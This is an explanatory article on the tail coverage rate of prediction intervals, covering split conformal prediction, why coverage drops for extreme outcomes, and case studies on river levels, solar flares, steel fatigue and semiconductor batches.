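# Tail coverage rate: testing whether prediction intervals hold for extreme outcomes

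## Prediction intervals and average coverage

A prediction interval is a range of values given with a forecast, along with a stated probability, called the nominal level, that the outcome will fall inside it. For example, a forecast of 210 cm for a river's peak level tomorrow might have a 90% prediction interval from 172 to 248 cm. Statisticians write the nominal level as 1 − α, where α is the share of outcomes the forecaster is willing to miss, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Prediction intervals differ from confidence intervals, which express uncertainty about a fixed unknown quantity such as a model's coefficient, because they have to allow for the scatter of individual outcomes.

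The usual way to check whether prediction intervals reach their nominal level is to measure average coverage, also called marginal coverage, which is the share of all outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, define it as the probability that an outcome lies in its interval for a case drawn at random from the population, and estimate it as the share of test-set outcomes that do so. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, give a typical example. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict voter turnout in US counties in the 2016 presidential election. They then used the errors on half the counties to set the width of 90% intervals for the other half. Four ways of making the intervals gave average coverage between 90.7% and 91.1%.

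All four pass that check, but it shows little about which outcomes the intervals miss. If 100 of 1,000 test outcomes fall outside their intervals, average coverage is 90%, even if those 100 include the 50 largest outcomes. The tail coverage rate, which counts only the extreme outcomes, would then be zero for those 50.

### Coverage and width

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity contains every outcome but is useless. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a variant that achieves exactly the nominal coverage by returning the whole number line with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise.

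Analysts therefore report average width next to coverage, and at equal coverage they prefer the narrower intervals. Methods with similar coverage can differ greatly in width. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) compares several methods at a nominal 95% on airfoil noise measurements. One covered 95.1% of outcomes with an average width of 14.2, and another covered 94.7% with an average width of 21.0, almost 50% wider. Coverage among extreme outcomes also needs to be read alongside width, because widening every interval can raise it.

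### Ways of making intervals

The simplest way to build a prediction interval is to assume a distribution for the errors. If they are normal with standard deviation σ, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.645σ. The textbook interval for linear regression uses a t-distribution instead and adds a term that widens the interval for unusual inputs. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, note that this interval has its nominal coverage at every input value, which is a very strong property. The property depends on the model's assumptions of a linear mean, normal errors and constant variance, and it no longer holds when they fail.

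The bootstrap uses observed errors instead of assuming a shape for their distribution. The analyst collects prediction errors on data kept out of training, draws from them many times with replacement, and adds each draw to the new point prediction. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these simulated outcomes are the ends of a 90% interval. The procedure assumes the errors have the same distribution for every input, and Randahl and colleagues warn that it tends to understate their variance.

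Quantile regression trains a model to predict chosen percentiles of the outcome directly, by minimising the pinball loss. For a percentile level τ and a prediction q, the loss is τ(y − q) when the outcome y lies above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it lies below. At τ = 0.95, an outcome one unit above the prediction gives a loss of 0.95 and an outcome one unit below gives a loss of 0.05, so the average loss is smallest when about 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction. Dewolf and colleagues point out that the percentiles used as interval ends often lie in the tails, where a network has the fewest examples to learn from.

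A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training uses Bayes' rule to update a prior distribution over the weights. Averaging the forecasts over the updated distribution gives a full distribution for the outcome, which is used to calculate the prediction interval. For neural networks, this average generally can't be computed exactly, so practitioners approximate it with a simpler family of distributions or with random samples. According to Dewolf and colleagues, Bayesian methods guarantee average coverage only when the computation is exact and the prior is correct.

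Dropout and deep ensembles measure uncertainty by how much several predictions for the same case differ. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's weights during training. If it is left on at prediction time, each pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction, and the spread over, say, 50 passes indicates the model's uncertainty. A deep ensemble uses the spread across several networks with different random starting weights. In common versions of both methods, the networks also predict a variance, and the interval is the mean prediction plus or minus 1.65 standard deviations, which again assumes normal errors. On two data sets with extremely skewed outcomes, Dewolf and colleagues found average widths that differed from the other results by about two orders of magnitude, and left them out as nonsensical.

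Split conformal prediction can start from any of these models, or from one that gives only a point forecast. It sets the interval width from a quantile of the errors on a calibration set, which is data held out from training. Dewolf and colleagues reviewed four classes of method (Bayesian, ensemble, direct interval estimation and conformal), of which only the conformal class guarantees average coverage without assuming a particular distribution.

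### Split conformal prediction step by step

In its basic form the method has four steps:

1. Fit a model on the training data.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the absolute error, the distance between outcome and prediction.
3. Sort the errors and take the one of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

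Suppose the river model has 19 calibration cases with these sorted errors in centimetres: 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 24, 27, 31, 38, 64. For a 90% interval, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 38 cm. A forecast of 210 cm therefore has an interval of 172 to 248 cm.

The largest error, 64 cm, affects the interval only through its rank. The interval would be the same if that error were 640 cm. The method controls how often outcomes fall outside the interval, but not how far outside they fall.

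A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99. With eight cases, the rank for a 90% interval is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight errors, so the convention is to set q to infinity.

Absolute errors give every case an interval of the same width, which works poorly when some inputs are harder to predict than others. Changing the score computed in step 2 allows the width to vary. Dividing each error by an estimate of the local noise makes the intervals wider where the noise is greater. Conformalized quantile regression starts from a pair of predicted percentiles and scores each outcome by its signed distance from the range between them. If the range contains too few calibration outcomes, both ends move outward by q; if it contains too many, q is negative and they move inward.

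### The guarantee and why it holds

For a new case with input X and outcome Y, and with C(X) for the interval, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee holds for any sample size and any model. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, so q is large and the intervals are wide.

The only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite list. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but Dewolf (2024) still calls it a strong condition in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*. Time series commonly violate it because neighbouring observations depend on each other. A shift in the inputs between calibration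 and use also violates it, for example when a river model calibrated in dry years is used in wet ones.

The model is fitted to separate training data, so its errors on the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, like the cases themselves. If no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n + 1 (largest). The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is at most q, which means its rank is at most k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. In the river example, 18 of the 20 equally likely ranks give coverage, so the probability is exactly 90%. Ties can only raise the probability of coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, coverage exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/(n + 1).

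### What the guarantee averages over

According to Colombo, the probability in the guarantee is an average over the calibration set, the new case's input and the new case's outcome.

The calibration set causes the least trouble. An analyst has only one, and an unlucky draw can leave the intervals too narrow for every later case. If the draws are independent, there are no ties, and (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the coverage from a given calibration set varies around the nominal level with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points for the 19 river cases and just under one point for 999 cases, so more calibration data largely solves the problem.

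Intervals that cover 80% of outcomes in one half of the population and 100% in the other have average coverage of 90%, and more data does not correct this unevenness. Feature-conditional coverage is stricter because it requires the nominal level among cases with the same or similar inputs. In its exact form, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α must hold at every input value x. Average coverage of 1 − α guarantees only a weaker version of this. Colombo shows that for any δ between 0 and 1, a share of at least 1 − δ of inputs has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. For 90% intervals and δ = 0.2, at least four fifths of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. At δ = 0.1 the bound falls to zero, and a method could in fact miss every outcome on a tenth of the inputs and still cover 90% overall.

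Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee exact feature-conditional coverage and still give useful intervals. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) credits this result to Vovk (2012), Lei and Wasserman (2014), and Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for any method that reaches the nominal level at every input for every possible distribution of the data. When the inputs vary continuously, so that no single value has positive probability, such a method must return a prediction set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, even if the distribution is well behaved.

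For any input x and any outcome y, however implausible, we can alter the population slightly so that a case is exactly (x, y) with a tiny probability ε. In the altered population, every case with input x has outcome y, so the method must include y in its set at x with probability at least 1 − α. A sample of n cases contains one of these added cases with probability at most nε. Otherwise it looks like a sample from the original population, so the method must include y there too, with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the set at x must include each possible outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

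One way around this is to make stronger assumptions, as the textbook regression interval does. Another is to require coverage only within each of a fixed number of input groups and calibrate each group separately, which leaves less calibration data for each. Requiring 90% coverage in every group of inputs that makes up at least a tenth of the population already makes the intervals much wider. One crude solution is to give everyone 99% intervals instead of 90% ones, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on width which suggests that no distribution-free method can produce much narrower intervals.

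Coverage can also vary across outcomes. Outcome-conditional coverage is coverage among cases whose outcome fell in a given range B, P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y ∈ B). Neither input-conditional nor outcome-conditional coverage implies the other. A forecaster knows the input before making the forecast and can therefore widen the interval for a river basin with a history of floods, but learns only afterwards whether the outcome fell in B.

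Randahl and colleagues report that standard conformal intervals often cover too little where outcomes are sparse and too much where they are common. In a skewed distribution, the sparse region is the long tail of large values. Outcome-conditional coverage can still be guaranteed in finite samples. In classification, where the outcome is a category such as a diagnosis, calibrating separately within each category gives each one the nominal coverage, and the prediction sets become informative once a category has roughly 1/α calibration cases. Ranges of a numerical outcome can be calibrated separately in the same way. The tail coverage rate is outcome-conditional coverage for one such range, the values beyond a high (or low) threshold.

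## Defining and computing the tail coverage rate

For an outcome Y, inputs X and an interval C(X), the tail coverage rate at threshold t is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y > t).

This is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, given that the outcome is larger than t. For unusually small outcomes, such as river levels in a drought, the condition becomes Y < t with a low threshold. The binned version splits the range of outcomes into bins and computes the coverage in each, P(Y ∈ C(X) | a < Y ≤ b). Average coverage is the mean of these values, weighted by the share of cases in each bin, so if the average is on target and one bin is below it, at least one other bin must be above it.

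Estimating the rate from a test set takes only counting:

1. Fix t before looking at the test outcomes.
2. Make an interval for every test case in the usual way.
3. Keep the m test cases whose outcome is above t.
4. Count how many of them lie inside their intervals. If the count is k, the rate is k/m.

If no test outcome exceeds t, the rate is undefined.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A natural choice for t is the 95th percentile of the training outcomes. The 95th percentile of the test outcomes is a worse choice because every test set has a top 5%, even one from a year without floods. In such a year the top 5% of days are ordinary days, and coverage on them shows little about floods. A test percentile also differs between test sets, so two results for "the top 5%" can refer to quite different river levels. An analyst who picks t after seeing which cases the intervals missed can choose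 a value that inflates the coverage rate.

*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) took the cut points between groups of steel samples from training data to keep the groups independent of the predictions being evaluated. One of the methods compared calibrated each group separately, so the groups also had to be the same at calibration and scoring.

Some fields have their own definition of an extreme event, which can serve as the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (Hong, Pandey and Aydin, 2026) predicts the strongest solar flare of the next 24 hours from images of the sun's magnetic field. Astronomers sort flares by X-ray intensity into classes A, B, C, M and X, and those of class M and above matter most for technology on Earth. With class M as the threshold, 90% split conformal intervals around the predictions of one neural network,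 MobileNet, covered 86.9% of all outcomes but 69.7% of the extreme ones.

With a fixed threshold, the analyst can't control how many test cases exceed it. If the climate or the process has changed since training, 2% or 12% of the test outcomes, instead of 5%, may exceed the 95th percentile of the training outcomes.

### How average coverage hides a failing tail

Suppose an agency issues 1,000 river level forecasts with 90% intervals, and 100 outcomes fall outside their intervals. If the misses are unrelated to the size of the outcome, about 10 of them fall among the 100 highest levels, and the tail coverage rate is about 90%. If instead 64 of the misses fall among those 100 levels, the tail coverage rate is 36%. The other 900 forecasts then have only 36 misses, so their coverage is 96%, and average coverage is still 90%.

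There is a limit to how bad the tail can be, and it depends on the tail's size. Let p be the share of cases with outcomes above t. The misses in the tail can't outnumber all the misses, so

p × P(miss | Y > t) ≤ α.

Dividing by p shows that the miss rate in the tail is at most α/p. The tail coverage rate is therefore at least

max(0, 1 − α/p).

Tail coverage equals this lower bound when every miss is in the tail. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use the same argument for groups defined by inputs in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, and it also holds for groups defined by outcomes.

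The table gives the floor for several tail sizes and levels of average coverage.

| Tail's share of all cases | 90% average coverage | 95% average coverage | 99% average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 25% | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Average coverage of 90% doesn't guarantee any coverage in the tails that people usually care about. For average coverage alone to guarantee 90% coverage in a top-5% tail, it would have to be 99.5%.

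Real methods can come close to the floor. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, simulated 10,000 cases with a strongly skewed outcome and made 90% split conformal intervals of constant width. Coverage was 90% on average, 98% or 99% in the three lower quartiles of the outcome, and 64% in the top quartile, where the floor was 60%. About nine tenths of the misses were in the top quartile.

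### Why coverage falls at the extremes

One reason is that predictions tend to be less extreme than outcomes. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the size of the effect for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. Among cases with outcome y, the average prediction is

μ + R²(y − μ),

where μ is the mean outcome and R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. The prediction therefore falls short of a high outcome by (1 − R²) times the outcome's distance from the mean, on average. Say the river's mean level is 150 cm and R² is 0.8. On days when the river reaches 350 cm, the average forecast is 310 cm. With the half-width of 38 cm from the earlier example, an interval around that forecast ends at 348 cm and misses the outcome.

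Least squares is unbiased in the usual sense, because its errors average zero at any given input when the linear model is right. The bias appears only when we group cases by outcome. Some cases have very high outcomes because of luck that no input could have revealed, so even a correct forecast's coverage in the tail is usually below its nominal level.

Measurement errors in the inputs shrink predictions further. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) shows that in linear regression these errors always flatten the fitted slope, whereas errors in the outcome leave the slope's expected value unchanged. Errors in the outcome still lower R², so they also add to the shortfall among the highest recorded values. A more flexible model doesn't avoid the problem. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) describes a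 small neural network trained on y = 2x with noisy measurements of x. Its predictions varied only about half as much as the true outcomes when the noise was as large as the true spread of x, and about 90% as much when the true spread was three times the noise. Linear regression shrank predictions by the same factor, and changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made no difference.

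Errors also tend to grow with the size of the outcome. In the simulation by Randahl, Williams and Hegre, the error multiplies the forecast, so a draw that turns a forecast of 2 into an outcome of 3.3 turns a forecast of 6 into 9.9. An interval of constant width has to cover both the small errors where most outcomes fall and the large errors in the tail. The 90% quantile of the errors mostly reflects the small ones.

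Boruah's steel data allow a rough check of how much this matters. The data set has 437 samples, with fatigue strengths from 225 to 1,190 megapascals (MPa). Over 50 random splits of the data, split conformal intervals averaged 97.9 MPa in width and covered 91.8% of outcomes. In the quarter of samples with the highest predicted strength, they covered only 75.8%. Errors in that quarter had a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa, compared with 15.7 MPa in the other three quarters. Half the average interval width is therefore about 1.2 standard deviations for the strongest steels and 3.1 for the rest. If errors were normal, 1.2 standard deviations would cover about 77% of outcomes, close to the observed 75.8%.

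Boruah grouped samples by predicted rather than realized strength, so the result is not a tail coverage rate. The grouping does separate the effects of shrinkage and interval width, though. The average error in the top group was −0.1 MPa, so shrinkage did not contribute and the whole coverage shortfall came from intervals that were too narrow. Grouping the same steels by realized strength would probably add to the shortfall through shrinkage.

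More calibration data with the same mix of cases would not correct the interval width, because extreme cases would be just as rare and their errors affect the width only through their rank. Hong and colleagues attribute the poor coverage of large flares to this kind of imbalance and suggest changing the mix of cases in the calibration set.

Letting the width vary helps only if likely extremes can be identified from the inputs. When Hong and colleagues trained MobileNet to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles directly, the intervals were slightly narrower for flares of class M and above (1.98 on a logarithmic scale) than for all cases (2.08), and they covered 46.0% of the large flares. Another network, ResNet50, widened its intervals for large flares from an average of 2.40 to 2.68, but still covered only 40.4% of them because the intervals were in the wrong place and the extra width was too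 small to compensate.

Errors in the recorded outcomes can also lower the rate, because selecting cases with extreme recorded outcomes also selects cases where the record is wrong. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) predicted tree heights from satellite images and compared them with about 49,000 space-based laser measurements. The 90% intervals covered 88% of the measurements, but among trees taller than 30 m, fewer than 70% were below the predicted 95th percentile, which is the upper end of the interval. Some of the worst misses were on cropland, where the laser recorded more than 30 m and the model's 90th percentile was below 10 m. Schrödter and colleagues suspect that the laser measurements are wrong there.

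### Out-of-control batches in chemical manufacturing

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, measured coverage by realized outcome on data from the Merck Group. The data cover about 1,200 batches of a formulated chemical for the semiconductor industry, made over five years. Partway through, a raw material supplier moved production to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches. The researchers used a random forest to predict one quality measure of the finished batch from raw material tests and environmental conditions. They built the intervals with CV+, a relative of split conformal prediction that needs no separate calibration set because it gets its errors from cross-validation.

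They sorted the batches by realized quality into 20 bins, each with 5% of the batches. Coverage was consistently above the nominal 90% between roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles, but dropped below 90% near the control limits, especially the upper one. Control limits are the plant's internal bounds for an acceptable product, three standard deviations either side of the process mean. The model's point predictions were also much less accurate near the upper limit.

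The model is useful to the plant if it can identify out-of-control batches, meaning those outside the limits, before production starts. Flagging batches whose point predictions fell outside the limits identified 1.9% of them. Flagging every batch whose 90% interval crossed a limit identified about 80%. Gao and colleagues point out that a user might still have expected at least 90%, since average coverage was almost always above its target.

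If an interval contains an outcome beyond a control limit, part of the interval lies beyond that limit, so the rule flags the batch. Since the rule flagged about 80% of the out-of-control batches, the tail coverage rate was at most about 80%. It may have been far lower, because the rule also flags a batch when its interval extends past the limit but stops short of the outcome.

Gao and colleagues consider several explanations. Training data are sparse near the limits, and some records may be faulty. They think the most likely cause is that variables missing from the data affect the product. When a batch goes out of control, the plant typically investigates and may find a cause that nobody had been measuring. If missing variables are the cause, recalibration could restore coverage only by widening the intervals, possibly beyond the distance between the two control limits. An interval that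 wide always crosses at least one limit, so the rule would flag every batch.

They also offer some reassurance, but I don't think it follows from their results. In practice, they say, the plant would use the model to choose raw materials that put the predicted quality in the centre of the acceptable range, where coverage was above 90%. But they measured that coverage among batches whose realized quality was central, whereas the plant would select batches whose predicted quality is central. Some of those will end up out of control and so count among the poorly covered batches near the limits.

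 The data are proprietary, so outside researchers can't regroup the batches by prediction to settle the matter.

### How many extreme cases are enough

The tail coverage rate is a proportion of m tail cases, so if the cases are independent and the true rate is c, its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/m). Suppose 90 of 100 tail cases fall inside their intervals. The exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 82% to 95%, so the result is compatible with either a good method or a fairly poor one. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 900 tail cases, or about 90,000 predictions if the tail is the top 1% of outcomes.

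Even a small sample can reveal a large shortfall in coverage. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of covering six or fewer of ten tail cases would be 1.3%. Smaller shortfalls require more data. If the true rate is 85% rather than 90%, it takes about 320 tail cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The binomial formula accounts for chance in the test set but not for an unlucky calibration set, which affects every test case. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats test-set chance as negligible once there are a million or more test cases, but the variation due to calibration remains. Repeating the whole procedure on different random splits captures both sources. Across Boruah's 50 splits, the standard deviation was 3.9 percentage points for average coverage and 10.9 for coverage in the top quarter,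 which had only about 22 samples in each test set.

In the article on their pintervals software, Randahl and colleagues interpret a gap between average coverage and the nominal level as a sign that the data are not exchangeable, if the gap is larger than chance would explain. A gap in tail coverage doesn't support that conclusion, because the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to the tail separately.

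#### Extremes that come in clusters

Extreme outcomes are often not independent. A single storm can keep a river above the threshold for a week, and a model that underestimates the first day will probably underestimate the rest. For the solar flare data, Hong and colleagues took an image every six hours and labelled it with the strongest flare of the following 24 hours, so one large flare can be the outcome for four consecutive images. If the four intervals always succeed or fail together, 100 tail cases carry as much information as 25 independent ones, and the standard error at 90% coverage is 6 percentage points instead of 3. Analysts can allow for this by counting each event once, or by resampling whole events when they compute the confidence interval.

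#### Comparing many bins

With many bins, some will show low coverage by chance. If Gao and colleagues scored all 1,200 batches, each of their 20 bins had about 60. Even if true coverage were 90% in every bin, at least one bin would show 83.3% or less with 78% probability, and 80% or less with 25% probability. A single low bin would therefore be weak evidence. Their finding is more convincing because coverage fell towards the control limits, where the prediction errors also grew.

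Reporting only the worst bin makes the problem worse. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), a paper on classification, notes that the coverage of the worst class carries all the noise of that one class. Percentiles are also unstable. Across 300 classes, the paper's correction raised the 5th percentile of coverage by 0.16 percentage points and the 10th percentile by 1.63. The paper therefore relies on the mean coverage of the worst few per cent of classes, which varies less. For a numerical outcome, a simpler safeguard is to choose one tail threshold in advance and treat the results for other bins as descriptive.

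### What to report beside the rate

Analysts should report the threshold t alongside the tail coverage rate and explain how they chose it, because the rate can change quickly with t. In the tree-height study, the predicted percentiles were within 5 points of their targets for trees below 25 m but far off for trees above 30 m. Analysts should also report the number of tail cases and, if the cases come in clusters, the number of separate events.

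Width belongs there too, and the MobileNet results for solar flares illustrate how strongly it can affect the rate. Hong and colleagues trained and calibrated the network separately for each nominal level:

| Nominal level | Average coverage | Tail coverage rate (class M and above) | Width (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.5% | 34.3% | 1.78 |
| 85% | 78.6% | 47.0% | 1.92 |
| 90% | 86.9% | 69.7% | 2.35 |
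| 95% | 90.9% | 86.1% | 2.98 |

From the first row to the last, average coverage rises by about 14 points and the tail coverage rate by about 52. The higher coverage comes from wider intervals, and the 95% intervals span a factor of nearly 1,000 in X-ray intensity, or about three flare classes. Average coverage is below the nominal level in every row, which Hong and colleagues attribute to differences between the months they used for calibration and for testing. Those differences may also explain some of the shortfall in the tail.

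Average width can mislead when some intervals are infinite. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (2026) therefore reports the share of finite intervals alongside coverage and length. At a nominal coverage of 99.5% on a claims data set, one method gave infinite intervals in 41.6% of cases, which the median length of its finite intervals would not show.

Finally, forecasters should count misses above and below the interval separately. An outcome above the upper end means the forecaster underestimated an extreme event, and one below the lower end means the forecaster overestimated it. For someone deciding how high to build a flood barrier, underestimates are far more dangerous. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) tracks the two ends separately, aiming for 5% of outcomes to fall beyond each end of a 90% interval. In its simplest simulation,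 with independent normal data, a benchmark method missed 5.1% on each side. The tree-height intervals had the same 5% target at the upper end, but more than 30% of the trees above 30 m were taller than their intervals' upper ends.

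## Other measures that go by the name of tail coverage

Researchers also use "tail coverage" for several measures that don't single out extreme outcomes. The tail may be the hospital patients whose outcomes are forecast worst, the two ends of a forecast distribution, the rare classes in a classification problem, or the small share of outcomes that fall outside a 99.9% interval. A method can score well on any of these measures and still miss most of the largest outcomes.

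### Coverage of the worst-covered units

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, used the exact phrase "tail coverage rate" for a different quantity. They worked with collections of time series, such as repeated blood tests from many patients. If each series has T test forecasts, the coverage of series i is

cᵢ = (number of its outcomes inside their intervals) / T.

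Their tail coverage rate is the mean of cᵢ over the 10% of series with the lowest cᵢ.

The 2022 measure does not take the size of the outcome into account. Suppose 100 river gauges each have 20 daily forecasts, and the intervals miss the two highest days at every gauge but cover all the others. Every gauge has 90% coverage, so the 2022 measure is 90%, even though none of the highest days are covered. Now suppose the intervals miss every day except the two highest at ten gauges, and cover every day at the other 90. The 2022 measure falls to 10%, even though the two highest days are covered at every gauge.

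Lin and colleagues had good reason to look at individual series, because split conformal prediction guarantees only that the intervals cover 90% of patients on average at any given time step. The same one patient in ten could therefore go without coverage at every step. Their companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022), proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee coverage within each series only if its intervals have infinite expected width. The argument resembles the one for feature-conditional coverage, with the patient's history as the input.

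#### What the 2022 experiments found

The two methods in the 2022 paper, TQA-B and TQA-E, change the nominal level for each series as its record of errors grows. TQA-B ranks the series by their recent average error, then gives wider intervals to those with the largest errors and slightly narrower ones to the others. At an overall level of 90%, the series with the largest recent errors gets roughly a 99% interval and the one with the smallest gets roughly an 89% interval. TQA-E uses only the series' own record of hits and misses. It raises the level after a miss and lowers it a little after a hit, and it sometimes gives an infinite interval.

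Lin and colleagues tested both methods on six data sets at a nominal 90%, using a recurrent neural network for the point forecasts. They scored the last 20 steps of each series and repeated every experiment 50 times. Average coverage was between 88.6% and 91.7% for the three methods below, but the mean coverage of the worst tenth of series was much lower:

| Data | Split conformal | TQA-B | TQA-E |
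|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts (MIMIC) | 62.2% | 71.6% | 80.7% |
| Health insurance claims | 66.0% | 74.2% | 81.5% |
| COVID-19 cases | 64.4% | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 64.1% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Electricity load, split by date | 58.5% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Electricity load, split at random | 68.8% | 75.3% | 81.8% |

TQA-B achieved its gains with almost no increase in interval width. Its average width divided by its coverage was within 1.5% of the same ratio for split conformal prediction on every data set. For TQA-E the ratio was 9% to 41% higher, even after the researchers replaced each infinite interval with one twice as wide as the widest finite interval.

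#### Selecting the worst units lowers the score

Even intervals with exactly 90% coverage would score below 90% on this measure, because picking the worst series after seeing the results also picks those with the most misses by chance. If every series had exactly 90% coverage and its misses were independent, the number of misses in 20 steps would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 2. The tenth of series with the most misses would average about 4.6, which is 77% coverage. Under these assumptions, a score of 62% should be compared with 77% rather than 90%.

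On the blood cell data, split conformal prediction scored about 28 points below the nominal level. Selection alone would explain about 13 of those points. The other 15 suggest that some patients' intervals really were too narrow, or that misses came in runs. TQA-E scored above 77% on all six data sets, which is possible because widening the interval after a miss can spread the misses more evenly than they would fall by chance.

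The effect of selection shrinks as series get longer. If every series had 90% coverage and misses were independent, the worst tenth of series would average 84.5% coverage over 100 steps and about 88% over 500. Scores from series of different lengths are therefore comparable only if each has its own benchmark.

#### Panel data with missing feedback

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) uses the same definition of tail coverage. It studies panels in which outcomes for related units arrive before the forecast is due. For example, the US stock market has closed by the time Tokyo opens. The paper's method, W-TQA, builds each interval from the errors of these related units, with more weight on units whose past features resemble the target's. When the target's outcome becomes available, W-TQA also adjusts the nominal level based on whether the interval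 contained it, as TQA-E does.

The table shows tail coverage on the four real panels at a nominal level of 90%. On the first three, the methods received only about a fifth of the target outcomes after forecasting them. The last column gives the score a method would get if its misses were independent and every unit had exactly 90% coverage.

| Panel | Forecasts per unit | Split conformal | W-TQA | Chance benchmark |
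|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly US stock returns | 500 | 63.6% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| Daily retail sales | 600 | 57.9% | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| Household electricity use | 600 | 64.6% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Tokyo stock returns | 100 | 72.7% | 85.8% | 84.5% |

Split conformal prediction falls far short of the benchmark on every panel, so its low scores mostly reflect real differences between units. W-TQA closes most of the gap. Its intervals ranged from 4% narrower (sales data) to 17% wider (electricity data) than those of split conformal prediction. Its average coverage was also higher, at 90.7% to 93.5% compared with 90.2% to 90.4%, which explains a small part of the improvement.

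None of this shows how the methods handled extreme returns or sales. If the intervals for a stock have 85% coverage, all of the misses could fall on the days of its largest price moves, or none could.

#### Groups chosen in advance

Choosing the difficult units before scoring them avoids the selection effect. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as writing software. The score combines benchmark results with measures of adoption, public sentiment and project activity. They called 15 of the agents volatile because sentiment about them differed widely between online platforms.

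When all agents shared one calibration, 80% intervals for the next day's score covered 64.6% of outcomes for volatile agents. Calibrating volatile agents separately from the rest raised this to 80.4% and made their intervals 22% wider on average. Selection can't explain the original shortfall, because agents were grouped by disagreement between platforms, not by coverage.

The paper's figures are not fully consistent, however. It reports 64.6% coverage for volatile agents and about 80% for stable ones, which would average about 75% over all 50 agents, but it gives the average as 80.4%. It also gives the number of volatile agents below 75% coverage as five in one place and 11 in another. It is plausible that volatile agents had lower coverage, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

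This group coverage is a form of feature-conditional coverage, because the forecaster knows the group in advance. It can be higher or lower than coverage of extreme scores. A volatile agent may have a score near the middle, and the highest score may belong to an agent whose scores are similar on every platform.

### Misses on each side of the interval

"Tail" can also refer to the two ends of the forecast distribution. For an interval from L to U, a tail-specific guarantee sets a separate limit on the misses at each end:

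P(Y > U) ≤ α⁺ and P(Y < L) ≤ α⁻,

where α⁺ and α⁻ add up to α. A 90% interval might allow 5% on each side, or 1% below and 9% above.

These probabilities are shares of all cases, whereas the tail coverage rate is a share of only the extreme cases. Suppose an agency forecasts a river's level every day with the same interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all past levels. If the river keeps behaving as before, 5% of outcomes fall above the interval and 5% below, as intended. Yet the interval misses every level above the 95th percentile, so the tail coverage rate at that threshold is zero.

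#### Calibrating the two ends separately

*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* obtains the two limits by running split conformal prediction twice, with signed errors instead of absolute ones. The first run, at level 1 − α⁺, uses the outcome minus the prediction to set the upper limit U. The second, at level 1 − α⁻, uses the prediction minus the outcome to set the lower limit L.

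If the data are exchangeable, the usual rank argument bounds the probability of a miss at each end separately. The total probability of a miss is at most the sum of these two bounds, so average coverage is at least 1 − α.

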